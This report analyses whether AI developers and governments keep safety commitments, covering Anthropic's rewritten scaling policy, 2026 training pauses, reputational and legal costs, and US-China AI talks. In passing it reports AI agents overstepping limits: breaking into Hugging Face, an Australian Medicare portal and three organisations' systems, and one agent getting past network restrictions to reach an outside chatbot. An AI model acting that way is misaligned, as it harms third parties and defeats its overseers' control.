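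Mistral objected that the method penalises open models. It publishes its models' weights, so the businesses that use them can decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. Axios also quotes its warning about "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". The objection to the method is reasonable for indicators that assume the developer controls how people use its model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework. Mistral promised to publish one when it already knew that its models were open.

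The Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The institute says OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and Google DeepMind has effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One grader thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

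The graders' sympathies matter less here because anyone can compare the old and new documents. The change is also large. In March 2025, METR listed conditions for halting deployment among the common elements of company frameworks. About a year later, four of the most prominent developers had loosened those conditions.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's change is the best documented of the four. The company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a similar framework. The policy set out graded sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply the next level's safeguards.

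Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which had reached version 2.2 by May 2025, describes itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contains that commitment.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
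| --- | --- | --- |
| Main promise | Don't train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Carry out a set of company plans whatever rivals do; recommend stronger measures to the whole industry |
| Pausing | Pause training if a model in training needs the ASL-3 security standard and Anthropic has not met it | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its main competitors can show strong safety measures and it can't match them |
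| Competitors | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones (in a footnote) | Most of the stronger commitments depend on what competitors do |
| AI that can do AI research | Show that risks are acceptable once a model can fully replace an entry-level researcher | The threshold is now a doubling of the pace of AI progress; the duty to show that risks are contained is a recommendation |
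| Reporting | Publish summaries of safety assessments when deploying a model | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic kept its existing protections and still promises at least ASL-3 safeguards, which it introduced in May 2025, for models that could help a novice make chemical or biological weapons. It gave up promises about more dangerous future models.

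Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem: if one developer stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. One executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, that governments have been slow to act, and that some of the safeguards it would have needed may be impossible for a single company. It could have made compliance easy by defining those safeguards loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

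The reasoning about competition is plausible, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had strong rivals. The first version of the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers still took the promise to pause as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

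Even with the exception, Anthropic's policy did change in 2026. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards high unless it could point to a rival's behaviour as a reason to lower them. Under version 3.0, it can go ahead unless it has strong evidence that its rivals are being careful, or clear evidence that it is well in front. Developers rarely know much about their rivals' unreleased models, and that uncertainty now favours continuing rather than stopping.

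The timing also gives reason for suspicion. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a more demanding one and no longer promised to show that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic says openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. By its own account, it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful rivals pressed ahead.

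Smaller changes had followed a similar course:

- In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It extended the interval to six months.
- In May 2025, the month in which it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and either may be right. It thought that the shorter interval led to rushed tests, and that few of its employees could steal a model. It also disclosed the late evaluations itself, which an unreliable company would have been less likely to do. Some later changes made the policy stricter. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic from outside, has been able to request external review of the Risk Reports. But the policy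 had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and to judge whether Anthropic kept a promise, an outsider first has to work out which version applied.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain a promise it won't fulfil. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could be very expensive. Under the new policy, it can acknowledge a high risk in a Risk Report without having to pause.

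They also point out that dropping the promise to pause lowered the reputational stakes of deploying a model without adequate safeguards. Under the promise, such a deployment would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that admits to an unacceptable risk and defends the deployment anyway. In terms of the inequality, Anthropic accepted a smaller loss of trust in February and reduced what it could lose by deploying a dangerous model later.

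Anthropic's Seoul commitment to stay below its own risk thresholds may still limit what it can do, since a company can't cancel that commitment by editing its own policy. But Anthropic now plans for cases where it would proceed with a model that poses significant risks in absolute terms, on the grounds that rivals' models add most of the danger. If it did so, critics could argue that it had openly broken the Seoul commitment. Anthropic could answer that signatories choose their own thresholds and that it had changed what it considered intolerable. Any signatory whose commitment to pause depends on what its competitors do faces the same problem.

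### Did any pledge require the pauses of 2026?

Events later in 2026 complicate the picture of a general retreat, because both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work for safety reasons.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

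On 20 September an agent in another training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

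At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These decisions required sacrifices, particularly from OpenAI, which gave up a planned product release. They are good evidence that developers will sometimes put safety ahead of speed, but they count as kept promises only if an earlier pledge required them.

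The best candidate for a kept commitment is OpenAI's decision to pause some work on GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it later shelved. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI appears to have followed its framework, or at least its spirit, but it decided for itself which controls were strict enough and began releasing the model on 3 September.

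The other pauses are harder to trace to a promise. OpenAI's training pauses in August and September followed incidents, not a finding that a model had crossed a published threshold. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the general purpose of the Seoul commitments, but whether they required it depends on thresholds that OpenAI set and on test results that outsiders haven't seen. The companies signed the White House Accord the day after news of the decision broke, so the accord can't have required it.

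Anthropic's pause seems to have been voluntary. Its policy required a delay only for highly capable models, and only if it had a clear lead or its competitors had all shown strong safety measures. Nothing suggests that it paused for either reason. In April, Anthropic had clarified that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it did not commit to doing so.

A voluntary pause gives customers and governments reason to expect that the company will react when its systems visibly misbehave. It is much weaker evidence about whether the company would stop because a written threshold required it to, when nothing had gone wrong and no one outside was watching. Both companies had also just been through embarrassing incidents, after which even an unreliable developer might have paused to fix its security.

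The pauses weaken one part of Anthropic's case for rewriting its policy, the argument about competition. Two leading developers stopped important work for weeks without an agreement that their rivals would do the same, and OpenAI still released its new flagship model days after its August pause ended. Both companies could evidently tolerate a delay of a few weeks. The promise that Anthropic withdrew could have required it to stop for much longer, perhaps until it had security that no company yet knows how to build. The argument about competition is therefore much stronger against an open-ended promise to pause than against a promise to stop for a few weeks.

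## What have AI companies lost by breaking or weakening commitments?

If concern for reputation keeps companies to their AI promises, the companies that broke or weakened theirs should have lost something, such as customers, staff, investment or government business. Several AI companies faced investigations and lawsuits in 2026, but these mostly came after harm, such as break-ins by AI agents or injuries to chatbot users. If people would have reacted the same way to a company that did the same thing without having promised anything, the reaction gives companies a reason to avoid the harm but no extra reason to keep their word.

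### What misconduct costs in other industries

Researchers have measured these losses in industries with longer records. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued for misstating their finances. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined companies that broke environmental laws. The asset manager Mirova has published a summary of that study's figures.

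| | Misleading investors | Breaking environmental laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | 585 companies, 1978–2002 | 478 violations, 1980–2000, with data on penalties for 148 |
| Average legal cost | $23.5 million per company | $13.2 million in fines or damages; $93.6 million for compliance or clean-up |
| Market reaction | $3.08 lost for each $1 of false value, on top of that $1 | Shares fell 1.69% on first reports of an allegation and 1.58% on formal charges |
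| Estimated loss of reputation | More than 7.5 times the legal penalties | Too small to distinguish from zero |

A company whose false accounts had raised its market value by $100 million lost that $100 million when the truth came out, plus an average of $308 million more. According to the University of Washington, where Karpoff worked, legal penalties explain only about $36 million of the further loss, and damage to the company's reputation explains about $271 million. Reputational damage here means the profits a company can expect to lose because it sells less and pays more to borrow and do business.

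The polluters' shares fell too, but their legal costs were enough to explain the fall. In the cases with data on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26% of a company's market value, while its shares lost only 0.62%, according to Mirova. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with more recent cases and found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant loss of reputation.

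The usual explanation for the difference is that fraud harms people who do business with the company, while pollution mostly harms people who don't. An investor who has been lied to can demand a higher return next time or refuse to invest. Someone who lives downstream of a factory may be far angrier, but has no contract with the company to cancel. Customers could cancel their own contracts on that person's behalf, but apparently few do.

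The estimates are less exact than they look. The fraud study subtracts the inflated value and the legal penalties from the total loss and counts the rest as reputational, so its estimate may include losses from other bad news about the business. But the gap between the two results is large, and it fits the earlier condition that observers must have something the company wants.

The fines themselves may do little to deter large companies. An earlier paper by Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, found that legal penalties for environmental violations were not significantly related to a company's size. A fine that worries a small manufacturer might therefore have almost no effect on a leading AI developer.

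### A voluntary programme in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has tried something closer to the AI pledges. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and made the public distrust chemical companies in general. The American industry's main trade association later made its members adopt Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on safety and pollution. The programme had no explicit penalties for members that ignored it.

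King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others. In this case, a public commitment and shared concern about the industry's reputation were not enough to make members improve faster than other companies. The study doesn't show that joining caused the slower improvement, because companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed in other ways that affected their pollution.

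The White House Accord also lacks penalties, but its six signatories are all famous. Outsiders can tell OpenAI from Google much more easily than they could tell one solvent maker from another. This should make it harder for a signatory to hide behind the others, if outsiders find out what each one does.

### Whom does a broken AI promise hurt?

AI companies make some promises that protect their customers and others that mainly protect other people. If a developer breaks a promise to keep a hospital's data private, the hospital could be harmed, and it can switch to another developer. A promise not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon mainly protects people who will never buy anything from the developer. By analogy, the earlier studies suggest that a company would lose a lot of business by breaking the promise about data and little by weakening the promise about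 weapons.

Some promises protect both groups. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had not hired them to do so. A bank that lets OpenAI's agents into its own systems might reasonably worry that they will exceed their instructions there too. But the bank would be reacting to what the attack shows about the product, and would have the same worry if OpenAI had never published a safety framework.

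Investors may become a more important audience now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. A listed company's lies to its shareholders about safety testing would begin to resemble the frauds in the 2008 study, whereas an openly announced change of policy would not.

### Customers and investors

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, publicly weakening its main safety commitment. Nine months later, investors still paid the full offer price of $83 a share when the company went public. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and the company was worth almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The shares closed the first day at $97.17, then fell to around $88 before trading opened the next morning.

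This is evidence against a crippling loss of trust. It is very weak evidence against a smaller one, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have been worth if it had kept the promise. There is no good comparison:

- OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, so no leading developer that kept one is available to compare with Anthropic. A customer who objected had nowhere obvious to go.
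- Anthropic was a private company in February, so it had no daily share price that could have fallen.
- The new policy took effect on 24 February, and three days later President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A customer who joined or left that week could have been reacting to either event.

Public use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, surged, and *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026), an analysis written for Congress, links the surge to the government's actions. Some of the new users may have admired the company for standing up to the Pentagon, while others may just have seen its name in the news. Either effect could have hidden a loss of customers over the weakened promise.

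Even now that Anthropic is listed, its share price will probably show little about the effect of a single policy change. The shares fell 13% between the opening and the close of their first day. A fall of 1.69%, the average when newspapers first reported an environmental violation, would be impossible to distinguish from movements of that size. The researchers could detect it only because they averaged hundreds of cases.

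A company could lose reputation even as its share price rose, because dropping an open-ended commitment to stop training may raise expected profits by more than the lost trust reduces them.

### Employees

Employees deal directly with the company, and the best ones can easily find other jobs, so we might expect them to react to a broken or weakened commitment more like defrauded investors than like people who live near a polluter.

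The clearest example is OpenAI, which in July 2023 set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to people familiar with the matter cited in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024), the company never delivered what it had promised. Anthropic, a direct competitor, gained from the dispute when Leike went to work there.

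In this case, OpenAI made a specific promise, apparently broke it, and lost researchers. But Leike needed computing power for his research, and he might have left over the shortage even if OpenAI had promised him nothing. The promise probably made things worse, because the team expected a definite amount and journalists could check whether they got it. Sutskever's departure is harder to interpret, because six months earlier he had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

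Other people have left because they lost confidence in a company's judgement more generally. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and said he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. Resignations like his show that employees care about safety, but not that they left over a broken pledge.

The harm to the companies is also hard to measure, because people who resign in protest make news more often than those who stay or accept a job offer. And a developer that loses its most worried employees may face less opposition the next time it wants to weaken a promise.

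### When a false promise breaks consumer law

US law can also hold a company liable for a false promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely both to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

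A company can therefore get into legal trouble for making a false promise, even if it never had to make one. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled, but the FTC later accused it of violating the settlement, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can fine the company for breaking the resulting order.

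The theory suits some AI promises much better than others:

- **False statements of fact.** If a developer announced that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC would have a fairly simple case, as long as customers cared about the audit.
- **Promises that a company later changes.** A promise doesn't become a lie just because the company changes its mind. The FTC would need evidence that the company never meant to keep it, or that it went on advertising the promise after dropping it. Anthropic announced its new policy openly, which makes a case over the change itself difficult.
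- **Vague assurances.** A company that promised "robust" controls could say that reasonable consumers don't take such words as a definite claim.

Deception law also requires that a statement affect consumers' choices. Parents may well choose a chatbot because its maker calls it safe for teenagers, but it would be harder to show that many people subscribed to ChatGPT because of OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons. Deception law therefore tends to protect people who already have a contract they can cancel more than it protects everyone else.

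So far, the FTC has mostly used the theory against AI companies that exaggerated what their products could do. In 2024, for example, it accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

Keith's (2026) *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* reported that an FTC spokesperson confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a person with knowledge of the inquiry said the FTC will examine whether the companies engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, and will probably look at harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*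 reported that in mid-October the agency demanded documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and content about privacy policies.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. But the incidents seem to be driving much of the investigation. The agency had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and the inquiry sped up as more break-ins became known. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause. That liability would not depend on whether they had promised anything. When the FTC confirmed the investigation, it did not say whether it had found any violation, and it has not publicly accused a leading developer of breaking a safety framework.

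On 14 October, eight states filed separate lawsuits accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and exposing children to harm, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reported that they are also seeking damages, the profits they say OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, and limits on OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves. OpenAI's spokesperson said that no system is perfect and that the company had introduced protections for younger users. The states have not yet proved their allegations in court.

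These lawsuits combine both kinds of complaint. The consumer protection claims depend on what OpenAI told the public. The states also argue that OpenAI created a public nuisance by exposing residents to danger, an argument they could make even against a company that had never mentioned safety. The states sued because of reported injuries to users, but OpenAI's assurances gave them additional grounds.

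If the consumer protection claims succeed, companies may take more care that their safety statements are true, but they may also make fewer of them. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the easiest way to avoid breaking a specific promise is to replace it with a vague one.

### Australia's complaint about late notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

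The government was angrier about how it found out. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. His own government was also slow, taking nine days to get the news to his office, according to emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

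On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and said the company had work to do "to rebuild trust with the Australian people". He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and would support a law requiring companies to report such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

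This reaction comes closer to a loss of trust than any other government reaction in 2026, because Albanese objected to OpenAI's lack of candor as well as to the harm. But his complaint did not follow from a broken promise. None of the main AI pledges sets a deadline for telling a foreign government about a break-in, and he could have made the same complaint about a company that had signed nothing.

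By 1 December, the practical consequences were a taskforce, a rapid review by government agencies and a stronger political case for an AI safety law in 2027. There are no known reports that Australia cancelled a contract with OpenAI or restricted its access to government work. In October the government was still keen for American AI companies to invest in the country. A new law would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, so it would do little to punish OpenAI for its own conduct. The government may have made private decisions about what to buy or share, which would take longer to become known.

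### What Anthropic paid for keeping a restriction

Anthropic suffered the harshest government reaction of the year for refusing to give up restrictions. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other companies signed contracts with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million each. The department later wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

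On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, but not from Anthropic. The designation also threatens Anthropic's sales to other businesses, because military contractors that rely on Claude face legal risk and disruption (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

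Anthropic has won one court case and lost another over Hegseth's two designations, which relied on separate laws. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one.

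The appeals court's reasoning matters for any company that keeps restrictions on its models. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The court accepted that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, and held that the government did not need to show hostile intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

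Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Samuel Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision is known as of early December, so the designation stands. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk.

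This partly fits the theory of reputation, although at first it looks like the opposite of what the theory predicts. The Pentagon saw Anthropic as an unreliable supplier because it believed the company would enforce its restrictions. A customer who wants the restrictions to hold would see the same conduct as evidence of reliability. So what a company loses or gains by keeping its word depends on which audience it needs more.

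Downs and Jones's test for separating lost trust from coercion gives mixed results. A worried customer would keep Claude out of weapons systems, where a refusal would hurt the military most. But an order to every federal agency, including those with nothing to do with weapons, looks more like an attempt to hurt Anthropic. The California judge found that the Pentagon had wanted to make a public example of the company. According to the Freedom Bunker report, the Pentagon also kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with considering Anthropic a dangerous supplier.

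The dispute came in the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Within four days, observers had conflicting evidence about the company, which gave up a demanding promise about future models but kept two restrictions on current ones despite heavy government pressure. On Downs and Jones's view, the two decisions are compatible because the stakes differed. Keeping the restrictions put a contract of up to $200 million and other government business at risk, while keeping the promise to pause might have meant losing its place at the frontier. Someone deciding whether to trust Anthropic's next promise should consider what the company could lose by keeping it.

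Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court in October that its ruling could discourage companies from adopting safeguards, as MeriTalk reported in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Their concern seems justified, because Anthropic has lost military business for keeping a restriction, while no government is known to have cancelled a contract because a developer weakened a safety promise. Anthropic easily absorbed the loss, since $200 million is about 0.01% of the value investors gave it in November, but a smaller company might have given in.

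### The antitrust suit over slowing down together

A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. If it instead agrees with them to slow down together, it may face an antitrust lawsuit.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs, who want to represent paying subscribers across the country, allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

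Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down for safety, not to a company deciding to do so on its own. Antitrust law generally treats agreements between rivals much more harshly than separate decisions. But the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies reached an agreement, and four executives praising the same idea on the same day may not amount to one. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked the government to support a global slowdown, but asking a government to act is very different from making a private agreement.

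No ruling in the case is known as of early December, and the lawsuit may fail. It could still affect what companies promise, because defending a large antitrust case is expensive even for a company that wins. Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the US government issue a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work.

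A joint promise to pause would answer Anthropic's objection about competition, but without a waiver it would carry a legal risk that separate promises do not.

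## Do governments' records on AI commitments affect trade, science or security ties?

When a government breaks a promise about AI, other governments can refuse it tariff cuts, military cooperation or a place in shared research. If a reputation earned in one field affects dealings in others, we would expect some governments to do this and cite its conduct on AI as the reason. They might also reward a government that has kept its AI promises.

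In August 2022, China cancelled military talks with the United States and suspended talks on climate change and drug trafficking. It publicly gave as its reason a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. As of early December 2026, no government is known to have done the same over a broken AI commitment.

Some cases come close to showing that a government's record on AI commitments affected its other ties, but other explanations usually fit them at least as well. Governments may settle AI and trade in one package because the same officials negotiate both. They may also treat a country well because it is an ally, or because it is too powerful to exclude. A case shows an effect only if governments would have treated the country differently had its record on AI been different.

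### What China and the United States have promised each other

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already published this policy in 2022, so China learned little from hearing it again. Xi's promise was newer and put slightly more at stake, but no outsider can inspect China's nuclear command systems to check whether he is keeping it.

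American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no second round followed while Biden was in office. Neither government seems to have suffered for letting the talks lapse. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to new talks on AI. They held the first in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

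Xi's visit to Washington later in September produced the incident channel and a date for the next round of the dialogue. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, pointed out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments published separate accounts instead, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. These nearly match, unlike the accounts of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November:

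| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | AI should always remain under human control |

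As of early December, there are no known reports that the November round took place or that either side called it off. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, said the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing for it through their trade negotiations. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month.

A missed date would be one of the few breaches of a government's AI promise that anyone could recognise. But either government could excuse it by claiming that the presidents' conversation was the promised exchange, because US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the leaders' meeting on 19 November would advance the dialogue.

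Neither side had promised much for the November round of US-China AI talks. Bessent expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, went further in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, arguing that the two sides should settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't. The last item would attach an explicit consequence to a broken AI promise, but there is no sign that either government has officially proposed it.

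Holding anyone to the Shenzhen understanding is even harder. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, so the American version comes from Bessent's television interview. He described it inconsistently there. AsiaOne quotes him first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then speaking only of "major" military actions and operations.

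The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. If an autonomous Chinese drone chose and attacked a target next year, Beijing could deny having promised what Bessent described. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

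### Has either side used the other's record?

The most relevant record is China's compliance with an earlier digital promise. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support others who did. Like the AI commitments, this was a political understanding and not a treaty.

Chinese hacking of foreign companies fell, but the security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014 and was reportedly preparing sanctions in the summer of 2015. Fear of retaliation therefore explains the decline at least as well as concern for reputation does. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces at about that time, which may have contributed.

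By late 2018, American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the promise. The US Trade Representative had already completed an investigation of Chinese technology practices and cited the hacking of American companies as one ground for action. The resulting tariffs covered about $250 billion of Chinese goods by September 2018.

This is the closest precedent for a government being penalised in another field for breaking a vague digital promise, but it is an imperfect one. The tariffs were meant to force China to change its behaviour, so they count as coercion under Downs and Jones's test. The investigation also covered other complaints, such as pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology. Stealing trade secrets harms commerce directly, so Washington could have imposed the same tariffs even if Xi had promised nothing.

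American officials are not known to have cited the 2015 promise in the 2026 AI talks, although they could easily have done so. Xi made both promises, and cyberattacks and AI incidents are similarly tempting to conceal. Bessent did complain about "dangerous" Chinese AI models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. But he used this to argue that American developers must stay ahead, and said in the same interview that competition wouldn't affect the military understanding.

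One explanation is that the promises demand so little that trust hardly matters. If China never uses the incident channel, the United States has lost almost nothing by setting it up. Distrust might instead deter the two governments from attempting more demanding agreements. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" for now, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Poor reputations could be part of the reason, but military rivalry would probably prevent such a treaty even between governments with perfect records.

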